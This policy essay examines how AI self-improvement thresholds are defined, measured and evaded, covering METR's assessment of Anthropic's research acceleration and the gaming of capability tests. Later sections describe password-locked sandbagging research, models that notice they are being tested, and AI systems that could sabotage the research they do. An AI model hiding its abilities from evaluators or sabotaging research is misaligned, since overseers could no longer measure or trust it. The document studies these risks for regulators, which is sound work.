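OpenAI's own figures show how hard it is to judge from outside whether a model has reached the company's High threshold for self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an agent-workday were equivalent to an engineer's workday, every researcher would have had about three assistants, and the threshold requires only one. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that none of the three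 models released in July reached High, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the same of the new versions of two of them released in August.

These statements don't necessarily conflict. An agent-workday measures effort rather than useful work, and the total may include agents running on other models. More than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, but mid-career engineers also ask for help, so this doesn't show that the agents were less capable than them. Outsiders would need to know what the agents produced and how much of it researchers would have done anyway.

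A job title can also imply more ability than its definition requires. According to Kahn, OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". By the company's definition, such a system only has to complete clearly specified research tasks while people direct it. This task-based definition leaves out much of what a good intern does, such as working out what a vague request means.

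Google DeepMind now sets its job-based threshold at the level of a team, and Anthropic sets its threshold at the level of a whole research staff. Google DeepMind's phrase "any team" is ambiguous because it could mean at least one team or every team. A model that could replace the team that cleans training data, but not the team that designs new architectures, would meet the threshold only under the first reading. Anthropic's "entire set" is clearer, but models would reach that threshold much later.

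Both versions also limit the cost. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at ten times their cost would be outside the definition until that cost fell. This limit makes sense for predicting when a company will automate its research, but less sense for a law about theft, since a government that stole the model might gladly pay ten times as much.

### Speeding up progress

If the concern is that AI will improve too fast for safety work and regulators to keep up, an outcome-based definition addresses it more directly by measuring how fast AI is improving. The usual measure is an acceleration factor, the present rate of progress divided by the rate in an earlier period. Anthropic sets the threshold at two and OpenAI at five, while Google DeepMind says only "substantially" and gives no number.

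Anthropic's 2025 policy had an outcome-based threshold above the entry-level researcher. It used "effective training compute", which adds the gains from better algorithms to the growth in actual computing power. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, compute had grown 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms had been worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training another 3-fold. Together these made about 35-fold a year:

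4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Progress of this kind compounds, so two years of it in one year means a 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, increase. Anthropic rounded this down to about 1,000. The threshold depends heavily on the 3-fold figure, which was an "informal estimate". If the true figure were 2, two years of progress would be an increase of about 550-fold, and if it were 4, about 2,200-fold.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the arithmetic. The threshold now applied once a model could "compress" two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this was unclear. According to Anthropic, it could have meant either that AI doubled the rate of progress in capabilities or that it doubled researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

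The difference is large because research also needs computing power, and faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. As a simple model, suppose the rate of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a power *a*, with everything else unchanged. To double progress, productivity must rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/*a*</sup>. If *a* is 0.5, researchers must become four times as productive, and if *a* is 0.3, about ten times. Anthropic described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. That description is fair if the company always meant capabilities, but anyone who had read the sentence as about productivity would now see a much higher threshold.

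Version 3.1 also replaced the February wording about what "a model could" do with wording about the pace that Anthropic observed or expected. It changed the baseline, which had been the years 2018 to 2024, to the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI.

The new baseline raised another problem. Suppose a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability scale. Chips then become scarce, and without AI the gain would fall to 5 points, but AI systems doing research keep it at 10. Progress is no faster than before, but it is double what it would have been without AI, so it meets version 3.1's test of a doubling.

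Anthropic decided in July that this shouldn't count. Under version 3.4, the rate must be double both the rate expected without AI and the "fastest rate of extended progress" (over at least three model generations) the company has observed without significant AI contributions. In the example, the developer would now have to gain 20 points a year. Version 3.4 also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead to" further acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could".

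Anthropic reasons that progress may well stay steady if a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI. That is sensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the developer in the example depends on AI for half its progress, and if chips become plentiful again, its models could start improving much faster with little warning. AI systems doing that much research could also sabotage it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for systems that it relies on heavily and that could carry out such sabotage, so a legislature that copies only the acceleration clause would leave out part of the protection.

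The double baseline also requires someone to decide when AI's contribution became "significant". Suppose the models gained 8 points a year until 2023, then 14 points a year over the next three generations. If AI contributed little to those generations, the fastest unaided rate is 14 and the threshold is 28. If it contributed significantly, the threshold could be as low as 16. A developer now gaining 20 points a year would be covered only in the second case. A statute could avoid this dispute by specifying the baseline period or the rate itself.

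Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the wording twice in less than five months. A company can revise its own wording far more easily than a legislature can amend a law.

### Expecting the speed-up

A developer can observe a doubling only after progress has been fast for some time. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's version are therefore important, because they allow the duties to start before the acceleration does. The 2025 policy had a similar phrase, "observed or projected".

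The word "expect" has no date or probability attached. If a company thinks there is a 60% chance that progress will double by 2028, it's unclear whether the company has already met the threshold. A drafter could write "considers it more likely than not that, within the next 12 months, the rate will double". A regulator could look for evidence in internal forecasts, budgets and board papers, much as courts use documents to decide what a company knew. But a company that makes no forecasts would have no recorded expectations, so the clause should also cover what a reasonable developer with the same information would expect.

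Google DeepMind's acceleration level requires that a model has "been used" to accelerate development. It therefore defines past use rather than capability, and doesn't cover a model that could double the pace of research but that nobody has yet put to work. The company partly makes up for this by setting "alert thresholds" slightly earlier than its main ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

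OpenAI's lagging indicator also measures progress that has already happened, and it takes longer to trigger. Six months at five times the 2024 rate produces two and a half years' worth of progress before the threshold applies. The critical essay puts the figure at about three years and favors a lower factor, like Anthropic's. It also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation. The framework gives the step from the o1 model to o3 as an example, but people could still dispute whether to count from when training begins or from when the company releases the earlier model.

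A lower factor also has a disadvantage, because a smaller speed-up is harder to detect. According to the essay, an Epoch AI estimate of how fast pretraining algorithms improve has an uncertainty range of roughly threefold. A fivefold speed-up should be distinguishable from that uncertainty, but a doubling might not be. Later stages of training are even harder to measure, so the essay may be right that some fivefold changes would also be hard to detect. A factor of two suits duties such as reporting and tighter security, where a false alarm is tolerable. For a compulsory halt, a legislature might accept a higher factor but shorten "several months", since waiting loses much of the benefit of stopping.

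OpenAI's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", is meant to give earlier warning, but such an agent would already outperform the best human researchers. The framework gives no test for it either.

### What outsiders can check

To check an outcome-based threshold, outsiders can compare the public scores of released models over time. But those scores leave out unreleased models, and a faster trend doesn't show whether AI, more chips or more staff caused it. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wordings require AI to have caused the acceleration. Anthropic needs only to find it "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration, which is a better standard for a law meant to act early.

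Other records can help establish cause. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power between uses, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to people. Outside groups can estimate headcount and computing power use from public sources. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

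Spending on agents shows how such a measure might work. Kahn reports that OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents in mid-August, and that researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If a researcher were paid $2,000 a day, an invented figure, agents would account for at least 23% of the combined cost at the median and 78% at the 90th percentile. An auditor could verify the share from invoices and payroll records. A high share wouldn't prove that research had sped up, because agents can be expensive and useless, but if the share rose as progress sped up, AI would be a more likely cause of the speedup.

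Outside evaluators are also scarce in this area. According to the essay on OpenAI's red line, the system card for GPT-5.5 listed external evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. A statute could require developers to give evaluators the records as well as the model, since testing the model alone won't show how much of the research it is doing.

Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder safeguards. A legislature could use a task test to decide when a developer must start keeping these records, and a comparison with a human assistant, like OpenAI's, to decide when it must tighten security. It could reserve the heaviest duties for an observed or expected acceleration. By then, the regulator would have a baseline to compare it with.

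## Testing whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic and METR spent much of the second half of 2026 trying to make such a comparison. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is double the earlier rate of progress, and in November the company decided that this threshold had been met. Their work is the fullest public attempt so far to check evidence against a capability threshold.

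### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), covering February to July, on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before, partly because models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

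METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

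Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold increase from a twofold one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than saying the figure was less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. A law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish their central estimate and its range, along with their conclusion about whether they have crossed the threshold.

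### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

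Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple form:

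expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because every model and benchmark is on one scale, evaluators can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

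METR then plotted the scores against time and fitted one straight line to those up to October 2025 and a steeper one to those after it. The acceleration factor is the second slope divided by the first. METR's main estimate was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic progressed almost twice as fast after October 2025 as before.

METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. A public release date would put a model on the chart later than it began to help with research, and would leave out models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

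### Why 1.9 could be 1.1 or 2.9

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and the factor then ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The range is wide because a point on the index need not represent the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Suppose three models released a year apart score 130, 145 and 175. The second gain is twice the first in points, but it may represent no more improvement if the hardest benchmarks are closer together in real difficulty than the index assumes. A statute that defined acceleration as "double the annual gain on index X" would give legal force to the index's assumption about difficulty.

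Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may understate Anthropic's earlier results, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, but the second mostly wouldn't.

Anthropic's models may instead have improved in a single jump when it built Mythos, its largest model family, with little other change in pace. The public models alone are fairly consistent with this, but METR thought the newer internal models made a lasting change more likely. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user refitted the chart with both a jump and a change of slope, and found that a new slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well.

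| Version of the analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
| --- | --- |
| Before the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| METR, other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |

The two-line method also treats the pace as constant after October 2025. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, has compared seven kinds of trend in its work on acceleration, several of which let the pace rise gradually. If Anthropic's pace rose steadily from its old rate and averaged 1.9 times that rate over the year, it would have been 2.8 times the old rate by the end. The company would then be well past a doubling threshold based on the current rate but just short of one based on the average over the last 12 months. A clause that requires a doubling should therefore specify the period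 over which to measure it.

METR's final judgement drew on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A regulator could reasonably increase monitoring on that evidence, but the same evidence would only weakly support a prosecution that had to prove a doubling.

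Even a precise figure of 2 would not quite have been enough to tell whether Anthropic had met the standard in its policy. METR compared the present with an average over 19 months, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy's baseline is Anthropic's fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI. If that pace were, hypothetically, 15% faster than METR's average, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.65. The policy also refers to "aggregate capabilities", and METR had much less evidence about open-ended work than about tasks with clear answers.

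### Separating AI from computing power and hiring

A company can speed up its progress by buying more chips or hiring more people, so METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It had figures for training compute and confidently ruled out faster growth in compute as the explanation.

The effect of hiring was harder to separate from that of AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff as a whole had no consensus. METR judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain.

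Anthropic's policy requires progress to reach double the rate expected without AI as well as double the fastest earlier rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, doubling the earlier rate does not meet both conditions. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 1 and the present rate is 2. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2, and the present rate is only about 1.7 times that. With AI's share still at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to meet both conditions.

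That conclusion depends on what would have happened without AI. Each discovery tends to leave harder ones for later, so the unaided pace might have fallen below 1, and a pace of 2 would then be more than double it. Anthropic would have to estimate how fast its research would now be progressing without AI, because it can't read that directly from its records.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Training compute, which METR ruled out, is different from the compute that researchers use to test ideas. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing them. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

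software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Some of that labour comes from hiring, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration, and a share of 45% would probably satisfy that. The requirement to double the unaided rate is stricter, because if AI supplies less than half of every increase, progress can never be twice as fast as it would be without AI, however fast it becomes. But Tadepalli's argument suggests that the company bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying. A lawyer could therefore count that compute as a result of AI, which would raise AI's share. A drafter can settle this by stating whether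 "progress due to AI" includes the effects of spending that AI made worthwhile.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

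The missing material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters legally because Anthropic's threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to more acceleration. Readers can use the published index to check parts of the case for a doubling, but they have to trust METR's conclusion about bottlenecks.

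METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how it sped up its research could help a rival do the same. A court applying a statute would still need to see the evidence, perhaps in a closed hearing.

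### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra also calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress.

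The calculation divides progress into growth in training compute, *c*, and growth in software efficiency, *m*, both measured as logarithmic rates. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For *c* + *m* to double while *c* stays the same, software efficiency must grow at *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its old rate.

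For the overall pace to double, software must improve 2.5 times as fast as before if training compute used to supply a third of all progress, or 3 times as fast if it supplied half. Anthropic's growth estimates for 2018 to 2024 give about 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and the compute used for experiments matter about equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute follows its previous trend, labour has to rise fourfold to double that pace and ninefold to triple it.

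Discoveries also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more help from AI. Cotra guesses that, after several months of acceleration, labour would have to rise perhaps tenfold, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The result depends on the assumptions. With the exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's model, the necessary rise in labour falls from 4–9 times to roughly 3.5–7.4 times. If the company expanded experiment compute as fast as labour, each would need to rise only two- to threefold. Davidson (2026) adds in *Updates from METR report* that some of the recent speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. That would further lower the necessary rise in labour.

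Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work in October. The average answer was about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's employees can't be compared directly with a threshold of two for the pace of research. The employees were asked about their own productivity, and 12 times as many experiments may not produce 12 times as many useful discoveries.

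Even if research labour had risen 12-fold, software would improve only about 3.5 times as fast (the square root of 12) under Cotra's model. If training compute previously supplied a third to a half of progress, overall progress would be 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast, before accounting for discoveries becoming harder to make.

Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each of the company's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed. In Cotra's model, doubling labour would raise the overall pace by only 20% to 30%, so an eightfold rise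 in code could be consistent with a pace of research well below the threshold.

### Three statements about one threshold

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in the following weeks. American securities law can make a company liable for materially misleading statements in such a filing, so Anthropic had a strong reason to describe the threshold carefully.

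Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out what the company wrote:

| Date | Document | Anthropic's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First week of November | First amendment to the filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The new model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | The company had met it |

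In the second amendment, Anthropic said its determination rested on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on its observations of current models.

The three statements can all be true together because the policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. On 9 November, Anthropic was assessing the evidence from one finished model. The next day, it made a forecast about its research, including models it had not yet built. Even if a model falls short of a doubling, it can give its developer good reason to expect one.

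The first statement is the hardest to reconcile with the threshold. Expecting to observe a doubling soon is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic would already have met it if it had expected one. "May imminently meet" is accurate only if the company considered a doubling possible but had not yet concluded that it was likely. That view could change within days without any new model, and METR's assessment, which came out between the two amendments, may have contributed to a change.

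In the system card, Anthropic also assesses whether Mythos 5.2 itself "met" the threshold. But the threshold concerns a rate of progress, and a single model provides only one data point for measuring that rate. Anthropic could sensibly conclude that Mythos 5.2 did not show a doubling, but assessing the model alone leaves it unclear which earlier models to compare it with. A statute should apply this kind of definition to the developer and require it to reassess its rate of progress whenever it completes a major model.

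It is harder to defend leaving future acceleration out of the August report's public sentence, since the policy already covered expected acceleration in July. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" covers only whether Anthropic had observed a doubling. By August, its central estimate was just under two and its models were still improving, so a reasonable developer might well have expected to pass two within months. In Anthropic's favour, it thought its estimate was probably too high, and METR's own team had not expected so much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

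The delay matters more when progress is fast. The determination came about three months after the August report. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress as it used to make in six months.

### What followed from the determination

Meeting the threshold triggers only the policy's planned safeguards, such as logs and outside review. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary. Version 3.4, which has the same threshold, was still current on 2 December.

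Anthropic did go further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary moves towards principles that he wants legislators to adopt.

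A pause on general release keeps a new model away from customers who might misuse it, but the developer's own researchers can still use it to build the next one. To prevent the runaway research that the acceleration threshold is concerned with, a legislature would also need to restrict internal use, for example by requiring a safety review before a new model is used in AI development.

Anthropic probably found it easier to conclude that it expected a doubling because the threshold required only logs and outside reviews. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning a stock market debut later in November that could be the largest ever. Logs and reviews would cost little compared with the value of that offering. If the same threshold had required Anthropic to halt development, its executives would have had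 a strong financial reason to conclude that they did not quite "expect" a doubling.

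## Preventing evasion of the definition

A developer can avoid a costly legal duty by changing the measurement that triggers it. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once officials use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that becomes a target. A test score that tracks danger well may stop doing so once a law gives developers a reason to change it.

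Suppose complying with a duty costs *C*, and lowering a model's score by one point without making the model less dangerous costs *g*. A company that cares only about money, and doesn't expect to be caught, will game the test if its model scores less than *C* / *g* points above the threshold. If the threshold is 70%, the duty costs $5 million and each point costs $1 million, models that score up to 75% will escape the duty. If the duty costs $20 million, models that score up to 90% will escape it. More expensive duties therefore need tests that are harder to manipulate.

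Developers advertise high scores, so most known distortions of AI tests raise scores. A threshold for a dangerous capability gives developers a reason to want low scores. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that scores are easy to change, but there is much less evidence about whether anyone has changed one to avoid a legal duty.

### Training on the test

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark of 500 software problems from public projects. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. Each of the three could reproduce some of the problem descriptions or the human-written fixes word for word. In one case the test required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 had learned it from the software's release notes.

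This was probably an accident, since developers train on large amounts of public code. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken, mostly for reasons other than leaked answers, and withdrew the recommendation. A statute that named either test would soon have needed an amendment.

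If leaked answers inflate a model's score, a capability threshold covers the model too early, which is usually safer than covering it too late. Inflated scores are more dangerous when the law compares a new model with a reference model. If only the reference model was trained on the answers, the new model could be more capable and still score lower. Inflated scores for old models also make later progress look slower, which would hide an acceleration.

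Scores are easiest to manipulate on tests with few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, written in late 2025, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of that year's best models. The topics of these tasks were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A developer could buy training data on those topics, and one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen its model's time horizon.

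Leaving data out of training can lower a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours but on none of the few that took two to four, and its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about cybersecurity training. If so, a gap in one field lowered an estimate that many people treated as a measure of general ability. The essay doesn't claim that any developer did this to change the result. METR staff disputed some of the essay's statistical criticism, but one of them agreed that the small number of tasks was a leading reason not to read too much into the results.

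### Weak tests and convenient tools

No public evidence shows a developer deliberately testing a model with too little effort to keep it below a threshold. Such evidence would be hard to find, because using one million tokens in a test instead of ten million looks like an ordinary way to save money. An investigator would need internal messages, or a second set of results that the developer hadn't reported.

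Developers choose test conditions that suit them when they advertise their models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) examines the footnotes to a model launch by the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot ran its model at maximum effort, mostly inside Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for coding agents. It compared the results with rivals' scores taken from public leaderboards, other companies' documents and its own runs. On one benchmark, it reported how many tasks passed a cut-off it had chosen instead of the raw score. Maier thinks the comparisons aren't like for like, but doesn't think the figures are wrong.

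A developer that wanted a low score could use the same freedom to pick its worst harness, which lowered one model's score by 28 points in Starace's experiments. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes one remedy, testing every model with the same setup. That removes the choice but may suit some models better than others. The setup also has to change as tools improve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that Epoch significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so a drafter should be careful about comparing scores from before and after that date.

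### Nvidia's chips just below the line

Export controls provide the clearest precedent for a product designed around a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. By early November Nvidia had the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data-transfer speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Euronews (2022) quotes the company's statement that the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". Fortune (2023) describes a second chip for China, the H800, which was also below the threshold.

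Nvidia had made a real change, openly and legally, but it left most of the danger in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the old rule were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. The new rule dropped the data-transfer speed and used two other measures:

- Total processing performance, which combines a chip's operations per second with the length of the numbers it works on
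- Performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres

The old rule covered only chips that crossed both of its thresholds, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one feature. The new rule required a licence for a data-centre chip if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92.

The density measure was meant to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. The A100 has a performance of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. A chip one-third the size would have a performance of 1,664 and the same density, and the rule would still cover it. A chip one-quarter the size would fall outside the rule because its performance would be 1,248, but the buyer would need four of them to match one A100. CSET explains that the rule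 counts small chips on one circuit board together, so sellers can't avoid it by combining them that way.

The agency also reduced the benefit of designing chips just below the licensing threshold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, sellers had to notify the government before exporting certain slightly weaker chips to China, and officials had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a performance of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which its export would have required notification. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

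There is no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately kept a model just below a threshold. Efficiency adequately explains why Anthropic has models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the company itself proposed a lower threshold. When a rule covers many companies, a regulator can look for a suspicious number of them just below the threshold. Many French labour rules begin at 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just under that size. There are too few frontier developers for that method to work.

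### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that used signals such as speed, air pressure and steering wheel position to detect an official emissions test. The emission controls worked fully during a test but mostly didn't in normal driving, when the American cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

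Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties. American law already banned "defeat devices", which are roughly features that make emission controls less effective in normal driving. The government could therefore punish Volkswagen for the software without showing that the official test was flawed.

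An AI developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability from a regulator's tests. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models also did badly on a test of dangerous knowledge that the researchers hadn't used in training. A regulator who didn't have the password would have underestimated what the models could do. Nobody has publicly shown that a developer has sold such a model.

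Recent models often consider that they may be in a test, so their behaviour there is weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

### Splitting the system or rewriting the threshold

A developer could also divide one system into parts. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A company trains one model to plan and another to write code, using 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for each. The law covers neither, although together they took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and may be able to do what a single covered model can. No developer is publicly known to have done this to avoid a duty. A statute can prevent it by treating as one system any models that a developer designs or operates to work together, much as the chip rule treats a circuit board. SB 53 similarly counts a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

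The best-documented way to evade a definition is to rewrite the threshold, although motives are hard to establish. Anthropic changed its acceleration threshold twice in less than five months. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the company also narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons, which now concerns only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other ways a model could help develop such weapons.

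Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change or ignore a threshold that its model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and to treat the threshold as crossed when a model is obviously risky but technically below it. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because they will be tempted to rationalise when a release is close. But he accepts that a company must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, because otherwise it will never write a strict one.

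### When a lower score reflects less danger

Developers should be free to get below a threshold by making a model safer, but it can be hard to decide how much credit they deserve, as Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 shows. Maier explains that the model had become better at hacking because its general training included security material. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model's parameters, so it removed security-related data from two later stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

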